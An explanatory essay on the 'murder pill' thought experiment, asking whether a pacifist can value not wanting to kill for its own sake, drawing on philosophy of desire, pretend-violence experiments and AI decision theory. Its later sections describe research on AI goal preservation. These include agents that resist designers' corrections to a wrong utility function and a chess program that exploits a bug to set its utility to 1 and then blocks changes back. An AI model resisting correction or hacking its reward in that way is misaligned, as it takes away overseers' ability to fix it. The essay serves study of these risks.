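# Whether Not Wanting to Kill Can Be Valued for Its Own Sake

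## The pill that would make a pacifist want to kill

The murder pill is a thought experiment about people who can change their own motives. Someone offers Mohandas Gandhi, who stands for a perfectly committed pacifist, a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it. His refusal has two possible explanations. He may refuse only because the pill would lead him to kill people, and he wants them to live. Or he may also object to becoming someone who wants to kill, even if he were sure that nobody would die as a result.

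The drug is an example of a *value-altering pill*, an imagined drug that changes what a person wants or believes to be right. Another example is a pill that makes a miser want to give money away. Such pills are useful in ethics and decision theory because they separate changes that usually occur together. In ordinary life, a man who starts wanting to kill also becomes more dangerous, so it is hard to tell which change he would mind.

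### Where the example comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, made the argument before Gandhi was used as an example. It appears in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he had drafted by 31 August 2006 and which was published in a 2008 volume on global catastrophes. He was answering people who thought safe AI was impossible because a powerful enough program could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die.

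Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, made Gandhi the pacifist who refuses the pill. (Yudkowsky may have used Gandhi's name earlier, but the chapter already contains the reasoning.) They inferred from his refusal that most agents will not change their own aims if they can correctly predict what the change would lead to. They concluded that the AI designers' task is to build a system that prefers to be friendly, rather than to add a conscience to one that does not.

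The case also appears on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio (2010) imagined a pill that would make murder "seem ok" and leave Gandhi's other values as they were. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self is uncomfortable with.

Yudkowsky's original pill changes what Gandhi enjoys, the 2010 paper's pill changes what he desires, and erratio's changes what he judges to be right. These can differ, since a soldier may want to kill an enemy without enjoying it and while thinking it wrong. The difference hardly matters if the point is that murders would follow, but it matters a great deal if the question is what Gandhi objects to besides the murders.

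### Four things he may care about

Gandhi might have any or all of these concerns when he turns the pill down:

1. that nobody dies by violence;
2. that he himself does not kill;
3. that he does not want to kill;
4. that he believes killing to be wrong.

A wish that nobody die by violence conflicts with a wish not to kill when one killing would prevent many. erratio imagines that, for some convoluted reason, only Gandhi can kill a researcher who is about to complete an artificial intelligence that threatens everyone. If Gandhi cares only about how many people die, he has a strong reason to take the pill and kill the researcher. If he also cares about not killing anyone himself, he has a reason to refuse, which the size of the threat may outweigh but does not remove.

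Not killing is also different from not wanting to kill. A Gandhi who swallowed the pill in a locked cell would want to kill but never do it. People also do things they don't want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who has a tendency to double-fault but no desire to. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and out of nerves he serves that way.

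Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic" separates the desire to kill from the belief that killing is wrong. Richard Kennaway summarised the plot in a reply to erratio. A robber shoots a pacifist's girlfriend during a bank raid and gets a short prison sentence. The pacifist wants to kill the robber but still opposes killing, so he buys an illicit drug that will convince him that people do not matter. The drug will remove the belief that stops him from acting on his desire.

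A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A *first-order desire* is a desire about anything else, such as the smoker's desire for a cigarette. Gandhi's wish not to want to kill is second-order, while his wishes that nobody die by violence and that he not kill are first-order. A wish to go on believing that killing is wrong is also first-order, because a belief is not a desire.

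Ordinary speech blurs this last point. "Gandhi's belief in non-violence" can mean his conviction that killing is wrong, or it can mean that he has no wish to kill. Even Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on means and ends, at one point writes "terminal moral beliefs" when he means values. The loose usage does some harm, because beliefs can be true or false and evidence can count against them. erratio compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is terrible. Charlie refuses a cure because he objects to being mistaken, and he thinks the cure would leave him with a delusion. Gandhi can object to wanting to kill without thinking that the desire would be a mistake about anything.

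One theory of desire, which may go back to Socrates, holds that to want something is simply to believe it good. This would leave no gap between what Gandhi wants and what he believes good. On the more widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, and Egan's pacifist presents no special puzzle. The philosopher David Lewis objected that equating desire with belief in goodness leads to inconsistencies within a standard version of decision theory, because a rational person revises her beliefs by one set of rules and her desires by another. Several philosophers have since proposed versions of the equation meant to escape his result, and the dispute is still open. But even Graham Oddie, who thinks that desiring a thing is a matter of its appearing good, allows that a person can coherently believe one course of action best and not desire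 to take it. That is enough to justify asking about Gandhi's desire and his belief separately.

### Valued for its own sake, and good in itself

A person values something *for its own sake* when he wants it even though he expects nothing further to come of it. Someone who hums a tune when alone, for no other purpose, values the humming for its own sake. Something is *instrumental* when a person wants it, or when it is good, only because of what it leads to. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver going to buy chocolate puts his car keys in his pocket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and takes the keys out again.

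Someone can want a thing for its own sake without wanting it above everything else. Yudkowsky considers a man who wants to save his sister's life but would let her die if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. He wants her to live for its own sake but wants the Earth to survive more, so it would be odd to conclude that her life was only ever a means to him.

Something is *good in itself* when it has worth apart from its effects and regardless of who wants it. If a hermit's happiness is good in itself, it is good even though nobody else has ever thought about him.

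Much of the confusion about the pill comes from treating these two ideas as one. By asking Gandhi the right questions, a psychologist could in principle establish that he values not wanting to kill for its own sake. But that is a fact about Gandhi, and no amount of information about his choices would establish on its own that not wanting to kill is good in itself, which is a claim about value. Either can be true without the other. A man may hate stepping on cracks in the pavement and go out of his way to avoid them, even though he expects no harm from them, and it does not follow that avoiding cracks has any worth. Conversely, freedom from murderous desires might be good in itself in a pacifist who never thinks about his own desires and cares only about the victims.

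The vocabulary makes the slide easier. Yudkowsky defines terminal values (his name for what people value for its own sake) as things "desirable" regardless of other consequences, and "desirable" can mean either that someone desires a thing or that it deserves to be desired. He also treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as near-synonyms, although "intrinsic value" in philosophy often means worth. His mathematical model is clearer than his English, because in it a terminal value is whatever a particular agent's preferences reward, whether or not the agent prefers the right things.

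Arguments from what people would refuse carry the same risk. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a well-known example, the experience machine. This imagined device gives its user the most pleasurable experiences possible in a simulation that feels exactly like reality, with no way back and no memory of having connected. Most people say they would not connect. Many conclude that life in the machine must be lacking in some way, and many philosophers go on to adopt a theory that love, friendship, knowledge and achievement are objectively good for a person. But the refusals show only what people want, and some may rest on instrumental worries, such as what would happen to the family left behind. Concluding that something is good requires a further premise, for instance that people who think carefully about such choices are usually right about them. Someone who infers from Gandhi's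 refusal that a peaceful will is good in itself needs the same premise.

### Expected utility in one sum

Decision theory mostly works with what agents prefer, rather than with what has worth. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For someone who prefers tea to coffee, it might give tea 2 and coffee 1. Since an action can lead to several outcomes, the theory scores it by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the action.

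Yudkowsky again uses the example of a man whose sister is sick, here with pneumonia. The man's utility function assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it.

- Give penicillin: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- Withhold penicillin: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

He gives her the penicillin, which has no utility of its own in the sum. It matters only because it changes the probabilities, so if he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep her away from it.

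If Gandhi is offered the pill instead of the penicillin, and his utility function counts only how many people die by violence, he will refuse it. Taking the pill makes futures with more deaths more probable, so it has lower expected utility, even though the function assigns no value to whether he wants to kill. This is *goal preservation*, which means keeping one's present goals because a future self who shares them will serve them better. A medical student does the same when she turns down a summer job at a bank for fear of coming to want money more than she wants to treat patients.

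Suppose instead that Gandhi's utility function also gives a lower number to any future in which he wants to kill, even if exactly the same people survive. He would still refuse the ordinary pill, so we can't tell from that refusal alone which function he has.

Gandhi could care only about the victims, or he could care about his own desires as well. Neither would be possible if everyone ultimately cared only about his own state of mind, but Yudkowsky argues against that claim with the example of a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies. If she had cared only about her own happiness, she probably would not have done it. A defender of the claim may answer that she acted on the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. That answer describes the mental process by which she chose rather than the outcome she was aiming at. Every choice involves a mental process,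 but it does not follow that the chooser is aiming at a mental state.

### The decision in order

We can test whether Gandhi objects only to the deaths or also to wanting to kill by offering him the pill again with a guarantee that nobody will die. A purely instrumental objection should disappear, as the driver's interest in his car keys did. If he still objects, he may value not wanting to kill for its own sake.

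Someone who reasons purely instrumentally might even want to give up their aims. Mestroyer, another reader who replied to erratio, imagined Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. They would want to swap aims. Alex would stop caring about music, but there would be more of it because Beth would start composing. A Gandhi who cared only about the number of violent deaths would likewise take the murder pill if it somehow prevented more deaths than it caused.

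If some objection survives the test, Gandhi has to judge whether not wanting to kill is good in itself, and how good it is compared with a human life. He might decide that his objection is a personal distaste, or that it responds to something that would matter in anyone. Even if no objection survives, the question is still worth asking, because not wanting to kill could have value that he has overlooked.

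The pacifist then has to decide how much his objection to having murderous desires should lower a future's utility. The victims' deaths already lower the utility of the futures in which he kills. If he subtracts more for the desires because they lead to deaths, he counts those deaths twice. The extra subtraction should reflect only the part of his objection that has nothing to do with consequences.

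The remaining question is on what terms, if any, he would give up the attitude. If he assigns it a fixed, finite value and each life saved adds the same amount of value, then enough lives will outweigh it. He may reject that and give the attitude *absolute priority*, a ranking in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another, as with someone who would bear any amount of pain rather than tell one lie. This is also called lexical priority, after the dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

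He may also say that the attitude is not for sale. A *protected value*, which many studies call a "sacred value", is one that its holder says may not be exchanged for money or similar goods, as a parent might say of a child. Such a claim is weaker evidence of absolute priority than it sounds, because a person can refuse every sum of money and still give way to save a life. A person can also give way by degrees. In Scott Alexander's variant, which inspired Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's story *The Tale of Gandhi and the Devil*, each pill removes only 1 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance to murder.

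## Testing whether a value is wanted for its own sake

*theorizing about desire* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw only to escape. If he gets out some other way, he doesn't mind never having had it.

Gandhi might value not wanting to kill only as a way to prevent deaths. To find out, we need a case in which his wanting to kill could not lead to anyone's death.

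### The paralysed man

Suppose a pacifist has an hour to live and can move only his eyelids. A machine will put a pill on his tongue unless he blinks. The pill will make him spend that hour wanting to kill, but it won't make him die any sooner. He can't hurt anyone, and nobody will ever learn what he wanted. The pill won't change his beliefs, so he will still think killing is wrong.

Whether Gandhi blinks or not, nobody will die by violence and he will not kill anyone. Of his four possible concerns, only not wanting to kill is still at stake. Goal preservation gives him no reason to refuse, since he will do nothing in that hour that could help or hinder his aims.

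If a man loses nothing by refusing the pill, his refusal is hard to interpret, because someone who didn't care either way might also blink to refuse it. So suppose the pill would also relieve an itch that he cannot scratch. A man who cares only about victims will take it to relieve the itch. If a man refuses and goes on itching, he is giving up that relief to avoid the desire to kill.

He might still refuse the pill for reasons unconnected with killing. He may dislike any drug that interferes with his mind, or expect to be miserable if he spends an hour wanting something he can't have. A different pill, which relieves the itch but makes him long to play the piano, would interfere with his mind just as much and leave him just as frustrated. If he accepts the piano pill and refuses the murder pill, he objects specifically to wanting to kill.

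The pacifist may also object only to how the desire would feel. But Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, points out that a person can want something without feeling anything at the prospect of it, and even without knowing that he wants it. We could therefore tell the pacifist that he will sleep through the hour. On the most widely held theory of desire, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sleeper can still want something because he is still disposed to pursue it if nothing prevents him. If the pacifist still refuses, he isn't objecting only to how the desire would feel.

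A rival theory holds that wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to happen. On this theory, the pill would make the man disposed to enjoy seeing a murder. A pacifist might find that more repellent than only being disposed to kill, so whoever offers him the pill should say which change it makes.

The method comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked which things would be good if they existed alone. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Moore was asking what is good in itself, whereas the paralysed man's choice is evidence only of what the man wants.

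### Violence with the victim removed

Psychologists cannot give people a pill that makes them want to kill, but they have asked people to perform violent acts that hurt nobody. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people dislike harming others only because they feel for the victim, an explanation called outcome aversion. The alternative, action aversion, is that the look and movements of a violent act disturb the person performing it even when he knows it will hurt nobody.

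The main experiment had 108 participants aged 18 to 35. One group performed five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant on the shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun into the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched an experimenter do the same things. A third group performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The experimenter described each action beforehand and stressed that it was pretend.

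The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, the resistance of the body's blood vessels to the flow of blood, which rises under some kinds of stress as small vessels narrow. They took readings either while participants spent a minute contemplating the action or in the minute after it. The average changes from rest were:

| Group | Contemplating the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
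| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

The group that performed the attacks reacted significantly more than either of the other groups. The difference appeared before the first action, when the average reaction was 89.8 among people about to perform an attack, 30.7 among those about to watch one and 29.9 among those about to do something harmless. Cushman and colleagues argue that concern for the victim would produce the same reaction in performers and watchers, because both expect the same outcome. The performers' stronger reaction therefore suggests an aversion to the act itself.

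The argument depends on performers and watchers imagining the outcome equally vividly. But a person holding a hammer over someone's leg may picture the broken bone more clearly than a bystander does, in which case concern for victims would explain at least part of the difference. The researchers accept that pretend violence can make people imagine real harm, but doubt that this explains the whole reaction. Embarrassment is another possible explanation, since pretending to cut a man's throat in front of an experimenter is more awkward than cutting a cardboard loaf. The researchers also dropped 33 participants from the physiological analysis because of equipment failures, experimenter errors or implausible readings, and the remaining readings varied widely within each group.

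A later study, *At the heart of harm* (Parton and McGinley, 2019), partly supports the finding. It compared people who performed pretend attacks with people who made physically identical but neutral movements. The pretend attackers reported more negative reactions, and their hearts showed a stress response. A second cardiac measure, which reflects vagus nerve activity, did not predict how averse people said they were to the actions, and Parton and McGinley conclude that they only partly validated the earlier method. Their comparison controls for movement better than the cardboard loaf did, but it does not separate performing from watching, so it can't show whether performers were reacting to the act or to an injury they imagined.

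The same aversion may affect moral judgement. In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues measured the vascular reactions of another 108 volunteers while they counted backwards in sevens, then asked how acceptable it would be to push one person off a sinking lifeboat to save everyone else. Among the 51 people with usable data, those who reacted more strongly to the counting rated the push as less acceptable (a correlation of −0.31), although their yes-or-no answers showed no such pattern. In the main experiment, people with stronger reactions were also less willing to endorse harming one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). Correlations of this size account for about a tenth of the variation in people's judgements, so concern for victims could still have a large effect. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, later developed a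 questionnaire that measures the two aversions separately, asking people how they feel about seeing others in pain and about performing the actions.

Of Gandhi's four possible concerns, these experiments bear on his wish that he himself not kill. They suggest that people can be averse to doing violence in addition to being concerned for victims. They don't bear on his wish not to want to kill, because the participants acted out violence without acquiring a desire to hurt anyone. The paralysed man, by contrast, would want to kill but be unable to move. An aversion is also weaker evidence than a refusal, and only one of the 108 volunteers in the main experiment skipped every action, though all were free to do so.

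### How the test can mislead

Anyone considering the paralysed man's choice has to ignore what murderous desires normally lead to, which is difficult. They may accept that nobody will come to harm and still picture a nurse leaning over the bed. One way to detect this is to change the odds. Suppose the man has a one in a million chance of recovering the use of his hands during the hour, and then suppose the chance is one in ten. If the person's objection is weak in the first case and strong in the second, most of it comes from concern for possible victims. If it is already strong in the first case, imagined deaths are a less likely explanation, though the person may not believe the odds.

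A refusal can also come from habit. The psychologist James Blair proposed that people become averse to violent acts through conditioning. A child hits someone, the victim cries, and the crying distresses the child. After enough repetitions, hitting distresses the child even when nobody cries. If the thought of wanting to kill has become unpleasant in the same way, a pacifist might refuse the pill without any considered objection to it.

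Blair's mechanism also suggests a way to tell habit from conviction. Cushman and colleagues note that signing a torture order does not look or feel like violence, so it may not set off the aversion even in someone who knows what the signature will do. We could therefore offer the paralysed man a pill that makes him want to have people killed by signing an order. If he objects to wanting people dead, he should mind this pill as much as one that makes him want to stab them. If he minds only the stabbing pill, he is probably reacting to the thought of knives and blood.

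People can also be wrong about their own motives. Frankfurt allows that a man may deceive himself about what he wants. P. F. Strawson called moral attitudes such as resentment and indignation "a prime realm of self-deception", though he did not think this a reason to dismiss them. In the pretend-violence experiment, people who performed the attacks and people who watched them reported similar increases in bad feeling, and only the vascular readings revealed a difference between the groups. A pacifist may also say that he cares about the purity of his will because the claim flatters him, or modestly say that he cares only about the victims.

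These errors mostly make an instrumental objection look like a non-instrumental one. But the test can also miss something that a person does value for its own sake. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring without expecting anything from it, yet have no interest in an identical ring from a shop. She values the ring itself, but because of its history. A pacifist may feel the same way about a peaceful character he has spent forty years acquiring. He might dismiss one hour of chemically induced bloodlust as no reflection on those years, and still be horrified at the thought of gradually becoming a man who wants to kill. So if the paralysed man takes the pill, we can conclude that he doesn't much mind a brief, artificial desire, but not that he values his character only for its effects.

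### How a means becomes an end

Suppose the pacifist refuses the pill and also says he first learned to distrust murderous desires because they lead to murder. It doesn't follow that his objection is instrumental, for a reason John Stuart Mill explained in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861).

Mill's clearest example is money. People first want money for what it buys, and in itself it is no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. But because money gets them other things they want, they come to associate it with pleasure and eventually enjoy simply having it. By then their wish to own money can be stronger than their wish to spend it, and it may keep growing while their interest in anything they could buy fades. Mill gives the same account of power, fame and virtue. People at first want to be virtuous because virtue brings pleasure and especially because it protects them from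 pain, but they can come to want it for itself as strongly as anything else.

The origin of a desire doesn't settle what it is now. Suppose a miser first wanted gold in order to buy things. If he is shipwrecked with his gold and still guards it on an island where there is nothing to buy, he wants it for its own sake. Similarly, the paralysed man may have learned as a boy that rage gets people hurt, and he may now object to the rage even when it can hurt nobody. The test is about what he wants today, so having first objected to rage because of its effects is no evidence that he doesn't now object to it for its own sake.

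Mill also held that people who want virtue for its own sake do so because knowing they have it pleases them, or knowing they lack it pains them. This seems to turn virtue back into a means to the agent's own pleasure. Mill replied that the pleasure is not a further goal, because finding a thing pleasant and wanting it are two descriptions of the same fact. On his view, virtue has become part of the person's happiness and is no longer a means to it. If we are not convinced, we can return to the version of the case in which the pacifist will be asleep and won't know that he has lost his peaceful will, so the loss can't pain him during the hour. The thought of it may pain him before he decides, but he could escape that pain by forgetting the matter. If he would rather stop the pill than forget, he is not just trying to feel better.

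In the same chapter, Mill distinguishes wanting something from pursuing it out of habit. A person who has pursued a purpose for long enough may keep pursuing it after he no longer enjoys it, and may come to want it only because he is used to pursuing it. A pacifist who has turned down violence all his life might likewise blink at the machine out of habit. We could test whether he wants a peaceful will or is only used to protecting one by asking him whether he would mind losing the habit.

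### Wanting a desire as a means

Not wanting to want to kill is a second-order desire. People can have such desires purely as a means to something else, even though they sound like ideals held for their own sake.

Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to crave the drug too. He has to want the real craving, because an imitation of the sensations would not teach him what it is like to feel drawn to the drug. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may make sure he can't get any. Frankfurt uses the case to show that someone can want a desire without already having it and without wanting to act on it. The case also shows that a person can want a desire purely as a means. If the doctor learned that the craving would teach him nothing about his patients, he would have no reason to want it.

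Gandhi may want to be without the desire to kill because it would endanger his neighbours, much as the doctor wants a desire because it will help his patients. The fact that Gandhi's wish is about his own desires therefore doesn't show that he has it for its own sake, and we still have to apply the test to it.

Frankfurt also distinguishes between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to move one to act. He calls the second a second-order volition and thinks only persons have them. The doctor has no second-order volition to take the drug, because he hopes the craving will never move him to take it. Similarly, the pacifist may mind having murderous desires at all, or he may mind only the prospect of acting on them. If the paralysed man minds only being moved to act by such desires, he has nothing to fear from the pill, because his desire cannot move him to act.

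In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis starts from the idea that values are, roughly, whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He defines valuing something as desiring to desire it, which is a second-order desire. He gives the example of an addict who longs for his high and hates himself for longing for it. The addict does not want to be sober, but he wants to want to be, so on Lewis's account he values sobriety and not the high.

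Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this account. He desires to desire the drug, but it would be absurd to say that he values it. The obvious fix is to require that the second-order desire be for its own sake, and Gilbert Harman considered whether it must be in "Desired Desires" (1993). The requirement excludes the doctor, who wants the craving only as a means, but it may not be enough. Suppose a man wishes that he loved opera, for no further reason than that he would like to be an opera lover. He meets the stricter definition, but he may value a certain picture of himself rather than opera.

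On Lewis's account, a pacifist who wants not to want to kill values not wanting to kill only if he also wants to have that second-order desire. People sometimes wish they didn't have their second-order desires. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel considered a man who wants a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and then concludes that he should get rid of that wish because it is spoiling his fun. A pacifist might similarly decide that worrying about the state of his own will is a form of vanity, and wish he could think only about the victims. He would then not value his peaceful will in Lewis's sense. But if he still blinked at the machine, for no further reason than to avoid wanting to kill, he would want a peaceful will for its own sake in the ordinary sense.

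### What second-order desires bear on

Suppose the pacifist does want, for its own sake, not to want to kill. Some philosophers have thought that second-order preferences should override conflicting first-order preferences, or at least add weight to the ones they favour. Donald Bruckner argued against both views in 2011. He holds that second-order preferences are irrelevant to actions aimed at ordinary ends, and matter only to actions that change or maintain what a person prefers.

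A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes illustrates his point. If she turns down a cigarette, she may still crave it, and then her wish has not come true. Her wish was about the craving, so it gives her a reason to buy a drug that reduces cravings. It gives her a reason to turn down the cigarette only if doing so will weaken the craving.

This matters for Gandhi when he has to choose between killing the dangerous researcher and letting everyone die. His wish not to kill and his concern for the researcher's life are both reasons to spare the researcher. His wish not to want to kill is not a reason, except that killing once might make him want to kill again. But if he can kill the researcher only by taking the murder pill first, his wish not to want to kill counts against taking it, because the pill changes what he wants. That wish is one preference among others, and Bruckner would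 rank it with the rest and give it no special authority. Gary Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt in 1975, pointing out that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict adds more desires without showing which should prevail.

Those who want to give second-order desires more authority can reply that these desires show which other desires are really the person's own. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out Frankfurt's later account, on which a desire is a person's own if she wants it to lead her to act and has no higher-order aversion to wanting this. The murderous desire that the pill produces would not meet this condition in anyone who kept rejecting it. Scanlon distinguishes the question of whether an attitude is part of who a person is from the question of whether he is open to criticism for it. If the machine gave the paralysed man the pill while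 he was unconscious, he might be blameless and still be dismayed to find that he now wanted to kill.

Experiments suggest that most people don't use Frankfurt's condition when they decide which desires belong to someone's true self. Knobe (2024) compares three cases in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, a blog post about research in experimental philosophy. In one, Sandra craves heroin and wishes that she didn't, and people tend to say that the craving is not part of her true self. In another, she has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes to lose it so that she can fit in with her friends. People tend to say that this aversion is part of her true self, which suggests that they don't think rejecting a desire is enough to disown it.

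The third case leaves out heroin so that people's opinions about drugs can't affect the answer. Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject but thinks, whenever she reflects on it, that she should study another. In cases like this, people tend to see the attraction as closer to the student's true self than the considered judgement. Knobe concludes that people assign good desires to the true self and bad ones to something else, and that philosophers were misled because the desires people reject are so often bad. His post gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strongly the studies support him.

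The findings concern what people believe about the true self, and those beliefs might be mistaken. But there are still reasons to doubt that the desire a person endorses is always the one that is really his. Pomona College's teaching notes on Frankfurt include a prompt for students to think of someone who would be freer if he acted on desires he wishes he lacked. A plausible example is a gay man whose church has taught him to be ashamed of his attractions.

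If Knobe is right, people tend to disown desires they consider bad. A pacifist who refuses the pill by saying "I wouldn't be myself" may therefore only be expressing his view that wanting to kill is bad, rather than a wish to keep the desires he has now. A cruel man who enjoys his cruelty could use the same words to refuse a pill that would make him gentle, and his refusal would fit his present desires just as well as the pacifist's does. Yet on Knobe's explanation, most people would tell him that the pill would bring out who he really is.

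## Checking how much the instrumental explanation covers

Goal preservation gives a pacifist a reason to refuse the ordinary murder pill even if he has never thought about his own desires. So before crediting Gandhi with a second-order desire, we should work out how far his other aims explain his refusal.

### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known version of the argument for goal preservation in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

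Omohundro's later example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. He says the robot would resist if someone tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its utility function contains nothing about checkers or about what its utility function should be.

The 2008 paper allows three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself. For example, an agent that wants to spend as much time as possible with a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome has to adopt that function. Second, an agent might be so short of storage that it gains by deleting parts of its utility function that it will almost certainly never use. Third, an agent might make itself vengeful, and let its enemies know, to deter them from attacking.

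In 2013 Omohundro added cases in which an agent gives up some of its aims because keeping them all would set those aims back even further. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new aims that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

Omohundro considers the exceptions rare and artificial, but most of them follow from the same reasoning as the rule. An agent usually refuses a change to its aims because the change would serve its present aims badly, but it accepts one that would serve them well. A shopkeeper who hates violence might take a drug that made him vengeful if he were sure it would frighten off every extortionist and he would never have to carry out a threat.

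An agent with a self-referring utility function is different, because it cares about its utility function for its own sake. A pacifist who minds wanting to kill, regardless of what that desire leads to, is more like this agent than like the chess robot.

### Scoring the future by present or future aims

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by the aims it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when an agent doesn't. In the paper's model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, and it does this at every step.

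Consider an agent that is deciding whether to keep its present utility function for next year. If it keeps the function, it will spend the year working towards its present aims, and the present function gives that year 3. The replacement function would give any year 100, whatever happened in it. An agent with the replacement would have no reason to work towards the old aims, so suppose that the present function gives the year after a switch only 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which would score the options as follows:

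| Agent | How it scores next year | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have then | 3 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, expecting to behave as it does now | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting its new aims to change its behaviour | 3 | 1 |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to switch. The ignorant agent is indifferent, since it doesn't realise that new aims would change what it does, and it may switch by accident. The realistic agent keeps its present function. It may correctly predict that it would give the year a score of 100 after switching, but that score doesn't matter to it, because it isn't trying to have a future self who gives high scores.

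Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, an agent that receives the maximum of 1 at every step has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, which no plan can exceed. A hedonistic agent can guarantee this total by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, so adopting one is always an optimal plan for it.

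Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program finds a bug that lets it type a command, in place of a move, that permanently sets its utility to 1. If it is hedonistic, it types the command, and afterwards it only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. If it is realistic, it predicts that it would then play worse chess, so it doesn't type the command.

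The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step:

1. The agent starts out acting as well as possible by its original utility function.
2. It considers a successor who would act less well by that function in some situation that might arise.
3. It foresees the worse action and scores it by the original function, so choosing this successor has a lower expected score than staying as it is.
4. It therefore never chooses such a successor. Any successor it does choose acts equally well by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

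The agent can still make harmless changes, such as one that helps it reach the same decisions faster. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since such an agent, by definition, chooses whatever leads to the best future as judged by its original function. Their comparison also shows that an agent needs both parts of the definition. It has to foresee how new aims would change its behaviour and judge that behaviour by its present aims.

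The most important detail for Gandhi is the assumption that the utility functions give the same number to any two futures that differ only in how the agent modified itself. The realistic agent therefore cares what it wants only insofar as that affects what happens, and it still refuses harmful changes. Everitt and colleagues note that its designers don't need to penalise self-modification. Likewise, a Gandhi who attaches no value to his own desires would refuse the ordinary murder pill.

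People can recognise both ways of scoring. A man who is miserable about a distant war might be offered a drug that would make him delighted with the world whatever happened in it. He should take the drug if he chooses by how satisfied he will be afterwards, but it is useless to him if he wants the war to end, because the war will go on.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result, and people don't always meet them. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour, which someone who tries an addictive drug out of curiosity may fail to do. And its utility function must not favour changes to that function. A novice monk who wants his aims replaced by whatever aims his abbot thinks best doesn't meet this third assumption.

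The proof also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops that assumption and concludes that an imperfect optimiser's alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Limited knowledge alone does not have this effect. So a pacifist who understands the pill but sometimes chooses badly could lose his aims without having a good reason to give them up.

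Keeping one's aims also has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct that function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will want to stop learning. For the same reason, a person who judged every possible change by his present values would avoid any friend who might improve them.

### How widespread the reason is

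Omohundro's claim is about almost all systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar one. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have any ultimate aims, but that a few means, including keeping its aims, would be useful for most possible aims. Gallow tests this with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

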